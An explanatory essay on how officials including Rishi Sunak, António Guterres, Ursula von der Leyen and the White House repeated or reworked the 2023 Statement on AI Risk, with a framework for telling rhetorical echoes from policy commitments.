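# How government speeches and declarations have repeated the 2023 AI extinction statement

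## The 2023 extinction statement and how to recognise an echo of it

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, signed by several hundred scientists, company heads and public figures. The full statement is one 22-word sentence. Its first 12 words are "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and the remaining ten are "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

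Within five months of the 2023 statement's publication, the UN Secretary-General had paraphrased its single sentence, and the President of the European Commission and the British Prime Minister had quoted it. Governments used milder terms in the declarations they negotiated with one another. Tracing the wording through these texts requires deciding whether each passage draws on the 2023 statement, and then whether the government behind it promised to do anything. Both decisions depend on what the statement includes and omits.

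### Who signed, and why the text is so short

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio head the list of signatories. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on the neural networks behind current AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic come next, so the heads of three leading AI companies were warning the public about the technology they build. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists writers of the field's standard textbooks and professors at Chinese universities, and notes that no leader from Meta had signed. Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research and shared the 2018 prize with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

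A few signatories were current or former public officials, including the US congressman Ted Lieu, Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. But all the signatories were individuals, not governments or companies.

In a short preamble, the organisers wrote that people were already discussing many risks from AI but found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. They wanted to open up that discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took such risks seriously. Common knowledge means that people share a belief and also know that others share it, so they can speak without fear of standing alone. Because the aim was to change what people felt able to say, a minister who only repeats the statement in a speech has already done much of what the organisers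 hoped for.

The organisers did have governments in mind, though. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that they published the statement to coincide with a meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council in Sweden, where politicians expected to discuss AI regulation.

The statement was deliberately short. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), the New York Times's report of the day, counted more than 350 signatories and quoted Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, on the reasons for its length. Hendrycks wanted to unite people who shared a general concern but might disagree about which risks mattered or what to do about them. He said a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. By contrast, in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had published an open letter demanding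 a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few of them came from the leading laboratories.

Leaving out the remedy won over the laboratories, but a drawback became visible within two days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier explained that he had signed without believing that AI could drive humanity extinct. He had been thinking about the part of the sentence that groups AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, and concluded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction". Nobody knows how many others signed on the same understanding. His case shows that a person could sign the 22-word statement while rejecting the word that made the headlines, and a head of government could quote it with the same reservation.

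### What the words commit a reader to

"Mitigating" a risk means making it smaller, and the statement doesn't specify how, so a research grant, a licensing law or an outright ban would all fit. The definite article in "the risk of extinction" presupposes that the risk exists, but the statement gives no probability. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could sign it, as could someone who puts it at one in two. "From AI" doesn't specify which systems or how they would cause extinction, although the press release refers to "advanced, future AI systems".

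The phrase "should be a global priority" contains the statement's verb and its claim, which ranks a problem. The critics Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) took it to mean that the problem ought to be among the most important and most urgent facing humanity. They argued, in a passage that Schneier quotes with approval, that other harms from AI were more urgent. That is a natural reading, but the signatories wrote "a" priority, which leaves room for others, and used neither "most" nor "urgent". The word "global" names nobody, and the text gives no date. DW observed on the day of publication that the text did not say what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who should be responsible for doing so.

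The next word, "alongside", is the one that later speakers have changed most freely. It puts AI on a list with pandemics and nuclear war without making them equal, just as a hospital can treat broken wrists alongside heart attacks. The signatories did not write "on a par with", which would have claimed equality. "Such as" marks pandemics and nuclear war as examples, so the omission of climate change implies nothing about climate change. The two examples serve only as comparisons, because governments already treat them as priorities. The statement does not suggest that AI might cause either of them.

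The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, immediately went further in the headline of its press release, which placed the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". That turns a claim about priorities into a claim about size and omits pandemics. In the same release, Hendrycks said that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risks of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort. Roose's opening sentence put the technology "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". By the evening of 30 May, three versions of the warning were circulating, each of a different strength, and the signatories had signed only the mildest. When António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, used "on a par" soon afterwards, and when campaigners later settled on "on par with nuclear war", they were repeating an exaggeration that had begun with the Center and the press.

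### Four ways to echo it

An echo is a passage in an official text that repeats or reworks the 2023 statement closely enough for a reader to show the link. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of echo | What the speaker does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed quotation | Gives the exact words and says whose they are | "Hundreds of AI experts wrote in May that 'mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority'." |
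| Paraphrase | Reports the warning in the speaker's own words | "The people who build these machines tell us that they could end human life, and that we should take this as seriously as nuclear war." |
| Substitution | Keeps the idea of very large harm but replaces "extinction" | "Leading scientists have warned of catastrophic harm from AI, and preventing it must be a priority for every nation." |
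| Change from comparison to pathway | Makes pandemics or nuclear war something that AI could help cause | "The scientists who signed that warning were right: AI could help a terrorist start a pandemic." |

An echo can be of more than one kind. The invented paraphrase also strengthens "alongside" into "as seriously as", and a speaker can, in the same sentence, replace "extinction" with a milder term and describe AI as a pathway to pandemics or nuclear war instead of comparing it with them.

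An attributed quotation is the easiest echo to identify. It commits the speaker to little, because "experts say X" is true as long as experts say X, even if X is false. Readers can learn more about the speaker from a paraphrase, because the speaker had to choose what to stress.

Substituting a milder term for "extinction" changes the content most. A catastrophe may kill a great many people without ending humanity, so a government can sign up to "catastrophic harm" while thinking talk of extinction absurd. Another government might believe in the extinction risk but sign the same text because other governments would not accept anything stronger.

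The change from comparison to pathway is easy to miss because both versions use the same nouns. The 2023 statement lists AI alongside pandemics as a danger in its own right, while the pathway version treats AI as a tool that makes a pandemic likelier. The pathway version is more comfortable for governments, which already have officials for biosecurity and nuclear weapons. It also lets them leave out loss of control, meaning a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Center, which published the statement, was also early to describe pathways. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, reported on 31 May that Hendrycks had emailed CBS MoneyWatch a list of "numerous pathways" to large-scale harm, including AI-made bioweapons. A politician who talks about AI and engineered viruses may therefore be following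 the Center closely while departing from the sentence it published.

### What shows a link

Exact wording is the best evidence of an echo. "Risk of extinction from AI" and "societal-scale risks" are unusual enough that two writers would rarely choose them independently. Small differences in punctuation don't matter. The New York Times, for example, printed "A.I." with full stops and added a comma. Naming the source also confirms an echo, whether the speaker mentions the Center for AI Safety or "the statement on AI risk".

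References to the signatories need more care, because the March letter also had famous signatories, and Bengio signed both. "More than a thousand experts" probably points to March. "The very people who run these companies" points to May, since the March letter had so few names from the leading laboratories and the May statement had three of their chief executives. Timing helps least, because a text from June 2023 could be responding to the statement, but many people were talking about AI that summer for many reasons. A date can rule out a link, but it can support one only alongside other evidence, such as a mention of extinction and of warnings from the industry's own leaders.

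The most common mistake would be to treat the phrase "existential risk" as proof of an echo, because governments were using it before the statement appeared on 30 May 2023. In December 2022 the U.S. Congress defined it in federal law as the "potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) then applied the term to AI, listing "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) among the long-term risks needing more research. The federal research programme NITRD dates that plan to 23 May, a week before the statement. A day later, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) reported that Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic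 had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats".

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, sent out in the week after the statement, mentions the American plan under a heading about policymakers paying attention, right after an item on Sunak's response to the statement. It does not say that the statement caused the plan, but a hurried reader might well assume so and get the order of the two wrong.

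Mentioning pandemics and nuclear war in one sentence is weaker evidence of an echo than it seems. A bill before the U.S. Congress in 2022 listed severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and threats from emerging technologies as examples of "global catastrophic and existential threats", and *Senate Report 117-254* on that bill named the abuse of artificial intelligence as one potential emerging risk. People who work on rare disasters had been making such lists for some time, and the 2023 statement borrowed a familiar form. An official text that puts AI next to pandemics and nuclear war might come from the same tradition without drawing on the statement. The case for an echo becomes strong if the text also uses "global priority" in the same passage or mentions the laboratory heads.

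### Speeches and communiqués

Where an echo appears matters as much as what it contains. A speech needs the approval of one leader's office, whereas several governments negotiate a communiqué and issue it jointly, usually at the end of a meeting, so each can object to a word. If "extinction" appears in a prime minister's speech but not in the declaration of the summit they hosted, a single delegation may have refused it. The omission is evidence of what the group could agree on, but only weak evidence of what any member believed.

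*G8 Summits and Compliance* describes a method in which the economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels count only the promises in a summit's communiqué. They ignore statements and press releases from before or after it, because they reason that the leaders have endorsed the communiqué almost as they would a contract. This method suits the study of a group, but it is too narrow for the study of one government, because a minister can commit that government to money and a deadline in a speech, though not other governments.

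### When a text contains a commitment

A commitment is a named actor's public promise to take a specific action, which others can later check. Rhetorical adoption is using a warning's language without making a new commitment. A test for telling them apart has to work on texts as different as a campaign-style speech and a forty-nation declaration.

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has the longest practice at this. Every year since 1996 its members have checked whether the G7, a club of seven rich democracies plus the European Union, did what its leaders promised. As the G7 Research Group's *Background on Compliance Assessments* explains, they first needed a definition that would separate firm agreements from the vague language around them. The current version is in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026).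 To count, a promise must be public and must meet five criteria:

- It is discrete, with an identifiable action or goal.
- It is precise enough to measure. "Peace" or "prosperity" alone will not do.
- Its verb binds politically. "Pledge" and "will" pass, while "welcome", "urge" and "emphasize" fail.
- It concerns the future.
- The members bind themselves. "We should" can count, and "all states should" cannot.

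If all seven G7 leaders had copied the 2023 statement word for word into a communiqué, it would have scored zero commitments under the Global Governance Program's rules. The program excludes any sentence that merely identifies an agenda or a priority, such as "sustainable development is a critical concern", and classes such sentences as "direction setting, not decision making". The phrase "global priority" puts the statement in that category, and its 22 words also don't include "we". The word "should" would not have disqualified it, because the Toronto coders generally read "should" in a summit text as a sign of intent.

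The Toronto definition is otherwise broad. The G7 Research Group's *G7/8 Commitment Data Sets, 1975-2006* can count a promise as a commitment even if it has no implementing measures, target or timetable, and can also count a promise to continue existing actions. A stricter test needs a way to describe how firm a promise is.

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, supply one. They describe international arrangements along three dimensions, each a matter of degree and each able to vary without the others:

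- Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds the parties.
- Precision is the extent to which the rule defines, without ambiguity, what they must do.
- Delegation is the extent to which the parties have given a third party authority to interpret and apply the rule or to settle disputes about it.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is high on obligation and precision and low on delegation. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East-West accord on security and human rights, was fairly precise, though its parties deliberately made it non-binding. The G7 itself is low on all three. Abbott and colleagues also distinguish legal form from content, since a non-binding declaration can have exactly the same substance as a treaty. An echo of the 2023 statement in a non-binding declaration can therefore have substance, depending on what else is in the text.

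Together, the two approaches give five questions: who has to act, what they must do, by when, with what money, and who checks. The first draws on the Toronto rule that members must bind themselves, and on obligation, since a law is more binding than a promise. The second and third are about precision. The fourth, money, is not one of the three dimensions, but the Toronto researchers record it separately, and a budget line is hard to fake. The fifth is about a modest form of delegation, for which an auditor or a parliamentary committee is enough and no new court is needed.

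This invented pledge answers all five questions: "By March the science ministry will spend £20 million on a laboratory that tests new AI models, and the national auditor will report to parliament on its work." Without the auditor and the date, it would still be a commitment, but a weaker one. "We will work with our partners to keep AI safe" names an actor but answers none of the other questions. The 2023 statement answers none of the five, but it was meant to be a sentence that almost anyone could sign.

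Stronger wording seems to go with more action afterwards, though the evidence is thin. The Global Governance Program sorts commitments into ambitious ones, whose verbs promise more than before, such as "adopt" or "build", and unambitious ones, whose verbs promise no more than before, such as "continue" or "support". For the 1996 Lyon summit, average compliance was 78% for the ambitious group and 60% for the other, across 21 commitments. For the 2025 Kananaskis summit, the manual reports a much larger gap, 78% against 35%, largely because its method halves the scores of the unambitious commitments before averaging them. Without the halving, the lower figure is about 70%, which is also the figure that the reported overall average of 75% requires. The remaining gap is about eight points, across only 20 commitments on subjects from wildfires to migration.

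Vague or non-binding language can also matter in ways that a test for commitments will miss. Abbott and colleagues point out that non-binding declarations can shape what states do and expect of one another, and that firmer agreements sometimes follow. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer was binding but mostly general, and the much more exact Montreal Protocol came two years later. A government that repeated the extinction warning without promising anything might similarly have helped to bring about an agenda change, a lasting shift in what governments devote attention, money, staff and law to, though that can only be judged years later.

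Even when a speech contains both an echo and a firm promise, the dates need checking. The UK Government's text of 24 May 2023 already mentions a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, to work on AI safety among other things. A later British speech could quote the 2023 statement and then cite that money, although ministers had announced it before the statement existed.

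## First official reactions, May to July 2023

### What officials were already saying

The British government was already using the word "existential" about AI before the 2023 extinction statement appeared. Its account of the 24 May meeting, published as a joint statement by Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, mentions "existential threats". A minister who used the word in June may therefore have been continuing the government's earlier usage rather than repeating the extinction statement.

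The joint authorship makes the 2023 statement's influence even harder to judge, because the same three company heads signed it. They may well have agreed to sign before they met Sunak, since gathering several hundred signatures takes time. Either way, they gave him their view of the danger in person, and his office would probably have picked up some of their language even if the Center for AI Safety had published nothing.

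The 24 May text doesn't mention extinction, pandemics or nuclear war, and it doesn't rank AI against any other danger. If a British official used those words after 30 May, the extinction statement is the most likely source. The text records that the participants discussed existential threats, but not whether Sunak believed in them. Most of it is optimistic, describing AI as "the defining technology of our time" and as able to transform humanity for the better, given the right "guardrails". Sunak kept using the word "guardrails" in his comments on the statement.

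American officials had no settled tone. Asher reported in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means…* (2023) that the President's press secretary laughed when a Fox News reporter asked whether "literally everyone on Earth will die". Less than two months later, the White House released its research plan, which treated existential risk as a subject for study.

### Two answers from the White House

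On 30 May a reporter told Jean-Pierre that experts now saw an extinction risk from AI "right up there with nuclear war and a pandemic", and asked whether President Biden agreed. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she did not answer yes or no. She called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said that the country had to mitigate its risk to seize its opportunities. She added that companies had to ensure their products were safe before releasing them. She then referred to "a letter that went out today from Elon Musk and CEOs" and left the public to read it.

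The President's spokeswoman was probably confusing the new statement with the March letter calling for a pause, which Musk had signed. Her use of "mitigate" doesn't echo the statement either, because officials already talked about AI that way. She presented the line as something Biden and the Vice President had already been clear about, and the British text of 24 May also pairs "mitigating the risks" with unlocking the opportunities.

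John Kirby, who spoke for the National Security Council, got a similar question the next day. The reporter got some details wrong (a "Center for Artificial Intelligence Security", a "dozen experts") but mentioned "human extinction" and asked whether the Council took the warning seriously. Kirby answered that the administration had taken "both the promise and the challenges" of AI seriously since coming into office, according to the White House's transcript of 31 May (2023). He mentioned a recent meeting with company heads, said there was promise and peril, and finished, "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously."

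"This" could mean the warning or AI in general, and everything Kirby said before it was about AI in general. Neither official announced anything new or repeated the word "extinction" or the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. The closest either came was answering "yes" to a question that repeated part of the statement.

The tone seems to have changed since the spring, but only slightly, and a different official was answering a different question, so little can be concluded from it. A warning signed by the heads of the leading laboratories is also harder to dismiss as a joke, which is roughly what the organisers had hoped for.

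### Sunak between 30 May and 12 June

Sunak retweeted the statement on the day it was published, commenting that the government was "looking very carefully at this", as STV News reported in *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He also told broadcasters that people would be concerned by "reports that AI poses an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear wars", and that he wanted them to be reassured.

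Sunak's remark clearly echoes the statement, because the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war was missing from his government's text six days earlier. He replaced "extinction" with "existential", which his office already used. His use of "like" also makes pandemics and nuclear wars sound like existential risks, whereas the signatories had called them only "societal-scale". He left out the claim that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories wanted governments to worry more, but Sunak responded to their warning by reassuring the public. His phrase "looking very carefully" doesn't commit the government to any specific action.

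Other people around Sunak were less reassuring. On 5 June Matt Clifford, who was advising him on the Foundation Model Taskforce, warned that AI could contribute to advances that "kill many humans" within two years, according to The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). This is a smaller harm than extinction, but Clifford gave a timeframe, which the 2023 statement does not. The next day Paul Scully, the technology minister, told a conference that people should not focus only on a "Terminator-style scenario", but accepted that badly managed AI could create a "dystopia".

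Sunak's own language became stronger in Washington on 7 June. LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023) quotes him as saying that "the creators themselves" had talked about "risks on a scale on parallel with nuclear war and pandemics". The phrase "the creators themselves" points to the May statement, not the March letter. The statement had called for AI extinction risk to be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, and Sunak turned this into a claim about the size of the risks. Guterres did much the same five days later. Sunak also said that he would not get into "scaremongering", and then that AI posed risks that were "not just existential" but included misuse. Taken literally, this means the Prime Minister said in his own voice that AI poses existential risks. But it was a passing remark in an interview, and he was more guarded when asked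 directly.

On the same day, Sunak's government announced that Britain would host the first major summit on AI safety that autumn (Security Council Report, 2023). This was a commitment because it specified who would do what and when, though it didn't specify funding or anyone to check that it was carried out. The 2023 statement probably didn't bring about the summit on its own. Eight days is a short time in which to decide on an international summit, and the 24 May text had already called Britain "well placed to lead the international discussion". The statement gave Sunak a better public reason for something his government was already moving towards.

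Sunak opened London Tech Week on 12 June. The official text, his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), begins with "a moment of huge opportunity" and Britain's place among the world's technology capitals. Later in the speech he warned about AI, but in milder, vaguer words than the statement's "extinction". UKTN (2023) quotes him as saying that AI's "very pioneers" were warning of dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all".

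Hassabis, who had signed the statement, joined Sunak on stage, and someone asked Sunak whether he believed there was an existential risk. Hughes (2023), in *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, reports that Sunak talked first about jobs and misuse, and observed that people had always used technology to do bad things. He then turned to systems with abilities their makers had not foreseen. He said these led to risks "that some would call existential", while others would put them "alongside things like pandemics or nuclear war".

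Sunak's word "alongside" also appears in the signatories' statement, and this remark was the closest he came to its wording until October, when he read it out in full in the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). But he attributed the fear of extinction to one group and the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war to another, as if the two groups disagreed. The signatories had made both points in one sentence, and one of them was sitting beside him. He called such talk "obviously concerning" without saying whether he believed it.

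### Guterres on 12 June

Guterres gave his press briefing in New York that same day. He had come to launch a policy brief on disinformation, and the extinction warning takes up only a few lines near the start of the transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. He said that alarm bells over generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) were deafening, and loudest from the developers who had designed it. Then he paraphrased the warning:

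| Element | 2023 statement | Guterres |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | "the risk of extinction from AI" | AI as "an existential threat to humanity" |
| The demand | "should be a global priority" | "called on the world to act" |
| The ranking | "alongside" | "on a par with" |
| The comparison | "pandemics and nuclear war" | "the risk of nuclear war" |

Guterres attributed all this to "scientists and experts". Replacing "extinction" with "existential threat" changes little, since the two are close in meaning. Omitting "the risk of" matters more, because the signatories had claimed only that a risk existed, while he described them as "declaring" AI a threat to humanity, which sounds more like a finding. He had also just been talking about generative AI, so a listener could easily have concluded that the experts meant the chatbots already on sale and not future systems.

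Omitting pandemics focused the comparison on nuclear war. This also suited the answer he gave later in the briefing about an agency like the one for nuclear energy, though there is no sign that he planned it that way.

"We must take those warnings seriously," he went on, and named three UN initiatives that would offer solutions. He then said that generative AI "must not distract us from the damage digital technology is already doing". Four sentences on hate, conflict, democracy and public health each ended with the word "now", and the rest of his prepared remarks dealt with digital platforms. Critics of the 2023 statement had also been complaining that present harms were neglected. But disinformation was the subject of the event, and he could have left extinction out, so it would be unfair to say he dismissed the warnings.

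The reporters' questions show that Guterres meant the May statement. Edith Lederer of the Associated Press asked about "this letter signed by 350 of the top scientists, including its makers", and he answered without correcting her. That number fits the May statement, not the March letter. Another reporter asked separately about a pause in development, which the March letter had called for. Guterres called it an interesting idea that would not solve the problem, because after some pauses "everything goes on the same".

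Like Sunak, Guterres had heard from a signatory in person as well as through the statement. OpenAI's chief executive, who had signed it, had recently attended a meeting of the UN's senior managers. Guterres found it interesting that the people building AI were the first to ask for regulation, but added that it was not clear what some of them meant by it.

When James Bays of Al Jazeera asked Secretary-General Guterres for his own assessment, Guterres went further than Sunak or the White House had. He warned of loss of control as his own view, without relying on the authority of experts. After praising AI's potential in health and education, he said that the "central question" for him was the possible removal of human agency. He said the world had to make sure that AI did not become "a monster that nobody will be able to control".

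He also made several offers:

- He would appoint a scientific advisory board within days, including two outside experts on AI and the chief scientists of UN agencies.
- He would create a high-level advisory body on AI immediately after the September summit on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030.
- He would support the AI summit that a member state had announced, evidently Britain's, and would not hold a rival one.
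- He would look favourably on an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites.

Guterres's plans for the two advisory bodies were commitments, since he said who would act, what they would do and roughly when, though he mentioned no budget and no one to check that he followed through. The proposed agency was not a commitment, as he said that only member states could create it, not the UN Secretariat. He liked the IAEA as a model because it is "knowledge-based" and has some regulatory powers, "even if limited". The idea wasn't his own. He said that others had already discussed it, and a CBS reporter linked it to OpenAI. His most detailed promise that day, a voluntary code of conduct, was mainly about disinformation.

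### The Security Council on 18 July

Britain held the Security Council's monthly presidency in July and used it to convene the Council's first formal meeting on AI. Security Council Report described the meeting as part of a wider British campaign to draw attention to AI. Britain circulated questions beforehand, including how the Council could prevent AI from worsening conflicts and instability. This question fits the Council's responsibility for international peace, but it presents AI as something that could lead to war.

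In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guterres thanked Britain for the debate and said that generative AI had "shocked and impressed" him. The headlines of the UN press release, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, feature his remark about a possible "defining moment" for hate speech and disinformation, present harms he had also stressed in June.

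The government remarks that led the news coverage were not about extinction. According to Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023), China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. James Cleverly, the British Foreign Secretary, who chaired the meeting, said that AI would "fundamentally alter" every aspect of human life. China's remark, which was about control, came closest to the signatories' concern but did not refer to their statement. Cleverly's remark described the scale of the change but mentioned no danger. Six weeks earlier, in Washington, his Prime Minister had cited the warning from AI's creators.

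## The speeches by von der Leyen and Sunak that quoted the statement

After speeches had paraphrased the 2023 statement over the summer, two leaders read it aloud in full. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission (the EU's executive), quoted it in the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, and Sunak quoted it at the Royal Society in London six weeks later. Both gave the exact words and attributed them, so the connection to the statement is clear. Their reasons for quoting it are less clear, because von der Leyen was trying to complete a law on AI, while Sunak had decided not to begin legislating.

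### Von der Leyen in Strasbourg, 13 September

Every September the Commission President addresses Parliament on the past year and the plans for the next. The 2023 address came less than 300 days before European elections and covered Chinese electric cars, farming, migration, Ukraine and EU enlargement, among other topics. *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, the published text, covers AI and digital policy in one chapter, just after the economy.

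Before quoting the statement, von der Leyen argued that the internet had opened minds but had also brought disinformation, harmful content and risks to privacy. The EU had responded with two laws on online platforms, and she wanted the same for AI. She mentioned what AI could do for healthcare, productivity and the climate, but warned against underestimating "the very real threats". She then read out the statement, introducing it as a warning from "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts".

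Von der Leyen called the threats real in her own voice, and extinction was the only one she named at that point. Taken at face value, this is a stronger endorsement than Sunak or the White House had offered. But she didn't explain how AI could cause extinction or how likely she thought it was, and she never returned to the subject. She then described AI as "accessible, powerful and adaptable", with civilian and military uses, and said it was moving faster than its developers had expected, which left "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it. People worried about extinction and people worried about deepfakes could both agree with these later remarks.

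She then proposed a global framework with three pillars: guardrails, governance and guiding innovation.

Von der Leyen used "guardrails" to mean the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. She had just quoted a sentence that calls reducing extinction risk a global priority, and then said her own "number one priority" was AI that develops in a "human-centric, transparent and responsible way". A good enough law could serve both aims, but the Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, more than two years before the statement, and had not designed it to prevent extinction. The quotation gave her a new reason to ask for the Act's adoption "as soon as possible".

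On governance, she called for a global body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments. It would study the risks and benefits of AI, with input from scientists, technology companies and outside experts. This proposal was the part of her speech closest to the warning, since governments can hardly prioritise extinction risk without a shared understanding of the evidence. Including companies would depart from the IPCC model, though, because the IPCC's members are governments and oil companies have no seats on it.

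Von der Leyen's one new announcement, in the part of her speech on innovation, was that the EU would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models. This does nothing to reduce extinction risk and arguably adds to it slightly by helping more firms build models, although start-ups sharing public machines were far behind the laboratories whose heads had signed the statement. She also promised to work with AI companies on following the AI Act's principles voluntarily before it took effect, and she wanted all of this to lead to minimum global standards for "safe and ethical use".

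Most of von der Leyen's proposals are too vague to count as commitments. "I believe we need a similar body" expresses a view, and the supercomputer initiative had an actor and an action but no date or budget.

The Brussels trade press treated the speech as industrial policy. Mangin's report for the bulletin Agence Europe, *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative to open up EU high-performance*, led with the supercomputers, noted that the initiative had no date yet, and then covered the IPCC-style body and the Act. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, was pleased that start-ups would be able to cut training times from months or years to days or weeks. Parliament's negotiators were due to hold their next round of talks on the Act on 2 October. The report covered the whole AI policy without mentioning the extinction warning that had introduced it. A specialist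 bulletin naturally leads with what is new, so the omission is weak evidence of what anyone in Strasbourg thought about extinction.

### Sunak at the Royal Society, 26 October

Sunak built much more of his speech around the warning. In the UK Government's text, he began by calling himself "unashamedly optimistic" and described the "easy speech" he would have liked to give, about the opportunities. That morning he had visited an eye hospital where researchers were building a model to predict strokes and heart attacks from a picture of the eye. But he said the right speech was the one about the risks. He also kept the reassuring tone of his comments in May, using the phrase "peace of mind" three times.

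Sunak first described how people could use AI to do harm. He said it could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, that terrorists could use it to spread fear and destruction on a greater scale, and that criminals could use it for cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud or child sexual abuse. He then said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, through what he called "super intelligence". He quoted the statement immediately after this, introducing it with the word "Indeed".

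With the word "Indeed", Sunak tied the statement to loss of control, although the signatories had not specified how AI might cause extinction. He presented AI as a danger in its own right as well as a pathway to other disasters, such as those caused by bioweapons.

Then he backed away a little. This was not something people needed to be "losing sleep over right now", he didn't want to be alarmist, and some experts thought it would never happen. He did not leave it there, however, and the argument that followed is the most careful that any leader had yet made from the statement:

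- The risks are uncertain and unlikely.
- If they came about, the consequences would be "incredibly serious".
- Many of the biggest developers of the technology are themselves warning about them.
- Leaders therefore have a responsibility to take the risks seriously "and to act".

People use the same reasoning when they insure a house. The argument doesn't require anyone to think extinction is probable, so it is hard to dismiss by citing sceptical experts. It also doesn't specify how much action would be enough. In June, Sunak had said only that "some would call" the risks existential. By October, he was arguing that they placed a duty on him, which was a real change despite his hedging.

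Sunak mostly proposed to study the problem. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said, calling this a point of principle. His reasons were that Britain believes in innovation and that nobody can write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand".

Just before that, Sunak had made a good case for not trusting the companies. They were the only ones testing their own models, they had incentives to compete to build the best models quickest, and they should not be "marking their own homework". If that is right, a public laboratory that can test a model but can't stop its release doesn't change those incentives. Sunak's defenders could answer that a government must be able to measure a danger before it can regulate it, and that saying he would not "rush" to regulate left room for a law later. But he did not say under what conditions he would introduce one.

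His announcements, with the sums he mentioned, were these:

| Announcement | Sum | Bearing on extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| The existing AI taskforce | £100 million, "already invested" | Direct: it assesses the safety of advanced models |
| An AI Safety Institute | None given | Direct: it would test new models for risks up to "the most extreme" |
| A global expert panel and a *State of AI Science* report | None given | Indirect: shared evidence |
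| An international statement on the nature of the risks | None given | Indirect: shared understanding |
| A supercomputer | "Almost a billion pounds" | None, unless safety researchers use it |
| Quantum computers | £2.5 billion | None |
| AI research on previously incurable diseases | A further £100 million | None |

The funding for computing and medicine comes to about £3.6 billion, roughly 35 times the funding for safety. The ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because supercomputers cost far more than testing teams and Sunak promised that government would share the new computing power. The timing is more informative than the ratio, because ministers had announced the taskforce before the statement appeared, and the supercomputer and quantum money came from the March 2023 budget. The only money Sunak presented as new on the day he warned about extinction was for medicine.

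Sunak's promise of an institute was still a commitment, because he said it would examine, evaluate and test new types of AI, and anyone could later check whether it existed. He gave no opening date or budget and did not say who would oversee it. He promised only to propose the panel at the Bletchley Park summit the following week, with members nominated by the countries and organisations attending.

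He also said that he would "push hard" there for the first international statement on AI's risks. A week before the speech, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that he was already pushing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", a softer term than the "extinction" in the statement he quoted.

### The same quotation, different policies

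| | Von der Leyen | Sunak |
|---|---|---|
| Whose authority | "Leading AI developers, academics and experts" | "The world's leading AI experts", then "the biggest developers" |
| Likelihood | Not discussed, but the threats are "very real" | "Most unlikely"; some experts say never |
| Route to extinction | None given | Loss of control of "super intelligence" |
| Law | Adopt the AI Act quickly | No rush to regulate |
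| Global panel | Like the IPCC, with companies at the table | Inspired by the IPCC, with members nominated by summit participants |
| New that day | Supercomputer access for start-ups | The Safety Institute; £100 million for medicine |

Von der Leyen used stronger words than Sunak, but she did not clearly endorse the statement more fully. She committed herself to so little about extinction that it would be hard to show she had contradicted herself. Sunak called the risk unlikely but accepted a duty to act on it, so his critics could fairly ask whether his actions matched his words, and they soon did.

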